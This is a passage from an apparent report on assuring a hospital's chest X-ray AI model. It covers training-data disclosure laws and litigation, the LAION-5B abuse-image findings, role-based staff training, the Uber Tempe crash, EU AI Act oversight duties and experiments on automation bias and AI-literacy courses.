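The form has three sections. One identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of each type of data in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two models in the same range could differ in the amount of training text by a factor of 10,000. Another section lists the sources. Providers must name large public data sets and, for material they collected from the web themselves, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content.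 Smaller companies may list fewer domains. For data licensed commercially from rights holders, providers need only state that they have licences and which types of data these cover. The last section covers how providers respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content. The European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

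Both laws are more useful to copyright holders than to anyone assessing safety. Neither expressly requires a developer to disclose known errors, the quality of the labels or the uses for which the data are unsuitable, all of which a datasheet covers. The European rules also require a developer to name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer that used a billion public images, the threshold would be 30 million, far more than the public chest X-ray collection contains. A hospital that wanted to test such a model on that collection could not learn from the summary whether the model had been trained on those images.

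The hospital's own model falls outside both laws. It is neither generative nor general-purpose, and AB 2013 does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public. Article 10 will cover its data once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

### What developers have published

The European duty took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, all from smaller or open projects, and added a fifth document, a Microsoft data card that resembled the official form but did not claim to be a summary.

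They split the form into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. One evaluator scored each check as 0, 0.5 or 1, and another verified the scores. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to important checks, to produce one score for transparency and one for usefulness, meaning how easily someone could find, understand and act on the information.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
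|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 (data card) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

On its card, Microsoft gave a useless answer to the question of whether it had used public data: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria scored highly, but it reported training only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little. The evaluators also scored the documents without checking them against the training data, so a fluent but false summary could have scored well.

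Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. In March they wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers still had not published any. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need summaries until August 2027, but most of these companies had released new models since August 2025. They argue that if small teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. This is a fair point about effort, but a small open project has fewer commercial secrets and is less likely to be sued over copyright.

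Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks about compliance. More companies may have lacked a summary, because any that were in talks would not have received this request.

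### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the sources and sizes of its data sets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets. According to the complaint, if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important data set that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. xAI calls forced disclosure an unconstitutional taking of property, and also argues that the law compels it to speak and is too vague to follow.

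In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. In the order, quoted by SoylentNews, he described xAI's account of the harm as "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" and found no proof that the law requires the company to reveal any secret. He also rejected the claim that consumers have no use for the information, since someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it. The law firm Jones Walker, in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, cautions that the ruling does not establish that the law is constitutional.

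xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position. One of them did press California on where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. As of 28 November the court had published no decision, and developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

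A 9 November ruling by the same court suggests how it approaches such laws. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* explains that the court let California require large companies to report their own emissions, which are facts about their business. The court held that requiring them to report suppliers' emissions, or their own judgements about climate risk, probably violates free speech. Most of the items AB 2013 requires developers to disclose, such as collection dates and whether they licensed the data, look like permissible factual disclosures. Explaining how the data further a system's purpose involves more judgement, so xAI may have a better argument against that requirement.

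The trade-secret objection has some force, because a list of sources could save a rival a lot of searching. How much depends on the level of detail required, which the law leaves unclear. xAI acknowledges this in its own complaint, according to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*. xAI's published disclosure names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. If that is enough to comply, the company has revealed very little. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the requirement to an ingredient label and point out that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. The Commission addressed the problem by requiring different levels of detail for different sources, so its form requires little about licensed data and nothing about the exact mix. If safety depends on details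 that a company has good reason to keep from competitors, the company can show those details to an auditor in confidence.

### What summaries leave out

Orr makes almost the opposite complaint, that OpenAI's California disclosure would describe nearly any large language model. It lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Orr also argues that more detail of the same kind would not help much, because a list of contents does not explain why developers chose them. Outsiders do not know, for example, how developers' web crawlers are set to prioritise pages. These settings can favour older, well-linked English-language sites, and they affect everything the developer does with the data afterwards. Documentation written at the end also tends to make a messy series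 of decisions look orderly and to omit the alternatives.

This is a good criticism of the two laws, but it applies less to documentation in general. A datasheet has questions about how the makers drew their sample and why it might not be representative. The decision log that AMLAS requires gives developers less opportunity to tidy up the story, because they keep it as they work. For the hospital, an entry stating that the team dropped blurred images in March because labelling was running late would be more informative than a total. A law could require such logs, although companies would presumably object to them even more than to summaries.

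Blankvoort and colleagues concede that the European form has significant shortcomings but consider it the best chance, for now, of learning what goes into the leading models. Even a bare list of sources is useful. Illustrators can use it to see which data sets to search for their drawings, and if somebody later discovers a hazard in a public data set, others can use such lists to trace which models learned from it.

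### Abuse images in LAION-5B

A German non-profit compiled LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used part of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. Its researcher David Thiel had compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images and found more than 3,000 suspected cases, of which outside checks confirmed about 1,000.

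Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public knows about this only because outside researchers could look inside the data set, and that a summary would not have been enough. The European form now includes a question about removing illegal content and mentions this material by name, but a developer could truthfully describe a keyword list and an automatic filter while some of the images remained in the data. Thiel needed the links themselves, and outsiders cannot do the same check when a company collects its own images and keeps them private.

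LAION withdrew the data set after the report. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. It could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and the cleaning did not change the models that developers had already trained on the data set.

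## Training the people who build and operate the system

A specification and a datasheet protect patients only if the people who handle the data and the model know how to use these documents. At the hospital, radiologists label the images and act on the model's output, developers build the model, and managers can take it out of use. A general course on AI does not prepare people for these specific jobs, so training should be based on what each person has to do.

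| Role | Must be able to | How to teach it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Apply the label definition consistently | A labelling guide and discussion of hard cases | A qualification test, then known images hidden in the daily work |
| Developer | Recognise faults in data that could harm patients | Study of past failures, time spent with users | Finding faults planted in a practice data set |
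| Operator | Notice wrong outputs and overrule them | Practice on the model's real errors | Unseen cases, some with wrong outputs |
| Manager | Decide when to stop the model, and keep the service running without it | Rehearsed incidents | A timed drill |

### Labellers and developers

A labelling guide turns the definition of a label into instructions. The hospital's guide would show clear and borderline collapsed lungs, along with common lookalikes such as a fold of skin whose edge looks like a lung's. It would also include instructions for handling images too poor to judge. Labellers then take a qualification test on images for which the hospital has better evidence, such as a CT scan from the same day. Experienced radiologists should take it too, since they may read X-rays well and still not follow the guide.

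For most images there is no better evidence, and the hospital can only compare labellers with each other. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose two radiologists label the same 1,000 X-rays and each marks 20 as showing a collapsed lung, but only 12 of these are the same images. They agree on those 12 and on 972 images that neither marked, which makes 98.4%. Two people who each marked 20 images at random would be expected to agree on

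$$p_e = 0.02^2 + 0.98^2 = 96.08\%$$

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.984 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.59$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By a common convention 0.59 counts as moderate, which fits the fact that of the 28 images at least one radiologist marked, they agreed on fewer than half. They should discuss the 16 disputed images, amend the guide and repeat the exercise on new ones.

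Kappa depends on how common the condition is, so the hospital can't compare a value from ordinary X-rays with one from its targeted collection. A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, because two radiologists who make the same mistakes will agree.

Agreement is also worth calculating separately for each thing people label. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport security officers rated X-ray images of luggage after an hour's illustrated introduction and six practice images. On a measure related to kappa, their agreement was 0.94 for how cluttered a bag was and 0.04 for whether an object looked unnaturally distorted. The low figure is partly because hardly anyone saw any distortion. The hospital may likewise find that its labellers agree about drains but disagree about small pockets of air.

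Developers can practise on a copy of a data set in which an instructor has planted faults, such as one patient's images in both the training and test sets, or a single hospital supplying all the undrained cases. To pass, they have to find the faults and explain how each could hurt someone. They also need to spend time with the system's users, who often know about hazards the software doesn't allow for.

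### Operators

The hospital's radiologists need to know how the model fails, in terms they can act on. If they know that it misses 30% of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, they have a reason to search unflagged images that show no drain carefully.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. Practice cases should therefore include collapsed lungs that the model missed and healthy lungs that it flagged, preferably real errors from the hospital's own images. The report also cites research showing that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, which is a good reason to show radiologists these errors in the first session, before they have seen the model succeed for a month.

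*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to discount correct outputs. The training practice set therefore needs plenty of correct outputs, and the hospital should record how often each radiologist rejects correct outputs and accepts wrong ones. Trials are needed to determine whether such practice changes behaviour on real patients, and some trials have tested trained physicians.

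A radiologist who notices an error must be able to overrule the model without asking permission. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU's legal requirements into questions for developers, including whether overseers can change outputs outside a list of predefined exceptions. If they can't, they have no way to correct an error that nobody foresaw. Radiologists also need time to check the model's output. If the hospital assigns each of them more images because the model is supposed to save work, anyone who checks properly will fall behind.

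Every update to the model can make this knowledge outdated. A new version might detect more undrained cases but miss more in patients lying down, and radiologists who had learned the old version's weakness would then check the wrong cases. Before switching versions, the hospital should give them the new error rates by subgroup and a short set of the new version's mistakes. Skills also fade even when the model stays the same. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which airport screeners needed both initial and recurrent training to reach and keep a high detection rate, and international rules require both.

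### Threat image projection

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists show the same effect. Only 2% of the hospital's patients have a collapsed lung.

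Many airports use threat image projection, in which software superimposes a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the software shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The software records every hit and miss. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

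Threat image projection measures screeners' skill reasonably well if they see enough images. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners rather than luck. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 159 to 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year. The number required tended to rise over time because average scores approached the maximum, which left smaller differences between screeners. Scores may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they started to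 recognise the images.

The scores also predicted performance on real objects. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags, and screeners found 79% of them. The odds of finding an item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on inserted images. Screeners did better on the inserted images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Some inserted images are too easy. The officers in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

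There is less evidence that inserted images make people better at finding real targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding trials with known targets and feedback raised detection of the ordinary rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, some students were given the same letter as the target in every added trial, and they improved only at finding that letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had been shown most often, which may explain this result.

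The participants were students looking for letters, and results from other studies are mixed. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen.

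If the hospital tried the method, it would have to insert images of collapsed lungs without drains. Inserting only treated cases might teach radiologists to look for drains, which is the mistake the model makes. If the inserted images equaled 2% of the hospital's 20,000 X-rays a year, there would be 400 of them, or 100 for each of four radiologists. By the airport's standard, a full year of scores would still be too imprecise to judge any one radiologist. The images would, however, roughly double how often a radiologist sees a collapsed lung. The software would have to remove each inserted image before anyone could treat a patient because of it.

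### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of where she had been each time the classification changed. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to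 brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over.

That operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and intervene in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

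The operator had completed Uber's training, which lasted at least three weeks. It covered the system's limitations and included practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, then work with a mentor on public roads. She had since completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

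Uber's supervision was much weaker than its training. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so the remaining operator had to do the logging as well as the watching. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In less than a year, the few checks they made, usually after someone reported a possible violation, caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's video before the crash.

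The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. As contributing factors it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address automation complacency (poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails). It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and it cited research showing that they do worse as failures become rarer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, and recommends saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement and measuring how well their oversight works.

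Uber had trained its operators fairly thoroughly for a task that training could not make them good at. More instruction on the system's limits would probably not have kept the operator watching the road through hours of uneventful driving. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it added training, with at least 30 hours of instruction and yearly recertification, but it also changed the job. It put a second operator back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

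The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate that plan, before allowing tests. It also asked the federal road safety agency to make companies' voluntary safety reports compulsory and to assess them.

The hospital's radiologists are in a better position than the operator in Tempe because reading an image is active work. Their position would be more like hers if the hospital asked them only to glance at each image and confirm the model's answer.

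### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a role like this one a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

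The courts' treatment of the Tempe crash largely fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She broke a clear rule, so it is hard to call her blameless. But 18 operators had been caught doing much the same, and a company that knows this can expect it to happen again.

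Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can take a realistic failure and work out whether an ordinary, conscientious operator would have the information, time and authority to prevent harm. If not, it needs to change the job or the system, since a training certificate would mainly be used to blame the operator for the accident.

### Managers who can stop a system

At the time of the crash, the Uber division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did the job as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Its operators practised for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but its software could not predict such crossings, and nobody was responsible for connecting the training with this limitation. Uber later created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams and let any employee in the division request a halt to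 testing.

The hospital should name a manager on every shift who can switch the model off, and agree in advance what would justify doing so, such as several missed collapsed lungs in the week after an update. This manager's targets should not depend on keeping the model running. The hospital can test the arrangement with a drill in which someone reports a series of misses at three in the morning, and time how long it takes to reach the manager, disable the model and go back to reading images without it.

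### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. Companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", taking into account people's existing knowledge, the setting, and those on whom they will use the system. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason for the change is that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

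The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations. Before the change, the Commission published answers on the old Article 4 that did not require certificates and suggested keeping an internal record of training. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data site, there is also a repository of organisations' own practices, gathered through two surveys. A hospital could probably satisfy Article 4 with a sensible course, even if some of its radiologists learned little from it.

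Two other articles set a higher standard for high-risk systems, once the rules for those systems apply. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The 2026 regulation did not rewrite either article.

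Article 14's requirement on automation bias is less clear. Read literally, it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, which a paragraph in the manual might achieve. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the provision should require measures that make the bias less likely.

The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for certain products, probably including medical devices, where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would still have to choose competent overseers and give them the authority to act.

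## Testing whether staff training works

The hospital needs to test whether teaching radiologists how the model fails helps them catch more of its mistakes. It has to choose at random which radiologists take the course and which do not, because people who volunteer for a course on AI errors are probably more careful to begin with. Both groups then read the same cases with the model's output beside each one. The testers know the right answers and have planted errors in some of the outputs.

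Evaluators who test training by planting errors in a model's outputs need to count both the wrong outputs and the correct outputs that each person rejects. A radiologist who rejected every output would catch every planted error but get no benefit from the model. If evaluators counted only the rejected errors, a course that just made staff more suspicious would look like a success.

A satisfaction survey can show whether staff liked the course and a quiz can show whether they remember it, but neither shows whether they apply it. A radiologist can correctly write on a quiz that the model misses 30% of collapsed lungs without a chest drain and still overlook one on a busy night. People are also poor judges of their own skill with AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their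 performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. According to the trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the training covered the capabilities of language models, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

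The group with planted errors scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the clean cases did not change, the errors lowered scores on the other half by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

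Because Qazi and colleagues trained every physician in the trial, it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to this kind of error after 20 hours of fairly sensible instruction.

The gap may also have little to do with AI, since bad information from any source might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that received the same errors from another source, such as a colleague's note. If any plausible source misleads physicians equally, practice in checking evidence would probably be a better remedy than a course on how language models work.

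An earlier trial in Pakistan tested whether trained physicians benefit from using a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 60 physicians took the training and were then randomly assigned to use either a model alongside the usual resources or the usual resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case. The model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, which suggests that they left a good deal of correct advice unused.

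The effect of the Pakistani course is uncertain because nobody assigned physicians at random to take it or go without. A similar American trial without such a course found almost no benefit from using a model, but comparing trials from different countries is a poor substitute for random assignment. That trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with a model and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. The American physicians were already scoring 74% unaided, so they had much less to gain than the Pakistani physicians.

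### Whether expertise protects people

Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with skin diseases in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two of them, close to the model's real error rate. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

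With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The corresponding changes for the prediction alone were 8.6 and 14.6 points.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease themselves. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. The AI's wrong predictions hardly affected them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

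That is plausible, but physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time cannot become much less accurate. Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, more of whom were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. However, that definition fits both people who follow the AI blindly and people who do not know the disease.

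Radiologists start from a much higher level, so their accuracy can fall a long way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those images wrong.

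The order of work may matter too. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the AI's suggestion and a written explanation before they had formed their own view, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points. The 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment, so the rise amounts to three or four people, and the order made no reliable difference to final accuracy. The hospital should still consider this possible effect, because its radiologists read each image after the model does.

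### Experiments that randomise the training

Few experiments have randomly assigned who receives training, and they are especially rare in medicine. Researchers who study courses for physicians tend to train everyone. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* found higher scores after an AI course but had no untrained group, because the researchers expected few physicians to take long tests without being offered a course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) tested medical students after a lecture on the limits of AI and also had no untrained group. A 2026 trial of warning signals in the interface recruited only AI-trained physicians.

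The largest relevant experiment is a 2023 trial with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits it. Each consultant was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of how to write prompts. One task was a brand strategy case in which GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a vital clue in the interview notes. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received the overview.

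Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead researcher, told MIT Sloan that people "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The overview may have made this worse by teaching people to get more out of the model without teaching them when to doubt it. A current model might well solve the case, but the result is about what people do when the model is wrong. A fair test would also measure whether people reject good advice, but this assignment gave the consultants none.

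Teaching doubt can also backfire. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to receive either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, or a short general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong for four of the puzzles.

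| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in how often students accepted wrong advice, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in how often they rejected correct advice (p = 0.025), although the groups were small. Students who read the longer text also gave higher ratings to their own knowledge of how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so anyone judging the text by a survey alone would have considered it a success.

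These percentages show how much depends on the number of errors the AI makes. With half the advice wrong, the students with the longer text made the right choice about it 57% of the time, and the others 63%. If the same rates held for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, the figures would be

$$0.1 \times 51.3\% + 0.9 \times 63.2\% \approx 62\%$$

for the longer text and

$$0.1 \times 44.1\% + 0.9 \times 80.9\% \approx 77\%$$

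for the short introduction. The better the AI, the more it costs to make people generally suspicious of it. Paderborn University reports a similar result from Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, who had people classify images with increasingly unreliable AI advice. Urging participants to be sceptical did not help and tended to make their performance worse.

Other short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data made people rely on it less when it was wrong. Chiang and Yin told people where to expect errors, and the hospital wants to do the same when it teaches staff about drains. Puppart and Aru point out that such experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust less than ChatGPT.

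Practice looks more promising than reading, though the evidence is weaker. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, these pupils and an untrained group solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information. Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the untrained group. They accepted almost as many of the good prompts as the untrained group did (74.4% compared with 79.2%). After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, about twice as often as the untrained group.

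The workshop seems to have made pupils more selective without making them much more suspicious. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, and dropped 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. Bad prompts are also different from bad answers. The pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied chatbots that repeat their users' mistakes back to them as advice. Teaching people about AI and prompting reduced the direct copying of wrong answers, but users' errors still spread into the chatbot's replies. The hospital's model takes only the image as input, so this can't happen there, but a hospital that used a chatbot for diagnosis would have to test for it.

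None of these experiments tested people more than two days after the training, so they don't show whether an effect would last for months.

### A test for the hospital's own staff

The hospital can run its own experiment without leaving anyone untrained. It can randomly assign staff to take the course this month or next month, and test everyone in between. Knowing they will get the course should also keep the second group willing to take part.

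A suitable test has 60 X-rays, with a third of the model's outputs wrong:

| Image | Model's output | Number | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | Not flagged | 15 | Overrule |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | Flagged | 5 | Overrule |
| Collapsed lung, half with a drain | Flagged | 20 | Accept |
| No collapsed lung, half with a drain | Not flagged | 20 | Accept |

The wrong outputs should be the model's real mistakes, on images that the course did not use and for which a same-day CT scan settles the diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the protocol for the trial by Qazi and colleagues, called for subtle, clinically important errors that a trained physician could identify. It also put the cases in random order so that participants would not spot a pattern. The hospital can open with a few correct outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and then put the remaining cases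 in random order. It should show the outputs exactly as radiologists see them at work.

Each radiologist should also read the same images without the model, at least a month before or after reading them with it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a radiologist who missed an unflagged collapsed lung was trusting the model or would have missed it anyway. Half the radiologists should start without the model, in case they remember some images from the first reading.

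**Sample size.** Suppose untrained radiologists reject half the planted errors, and the hospital would consider the course worthwhile if trained ones rejected 70%. The usual formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.21)}{0.04} \approx 90$$

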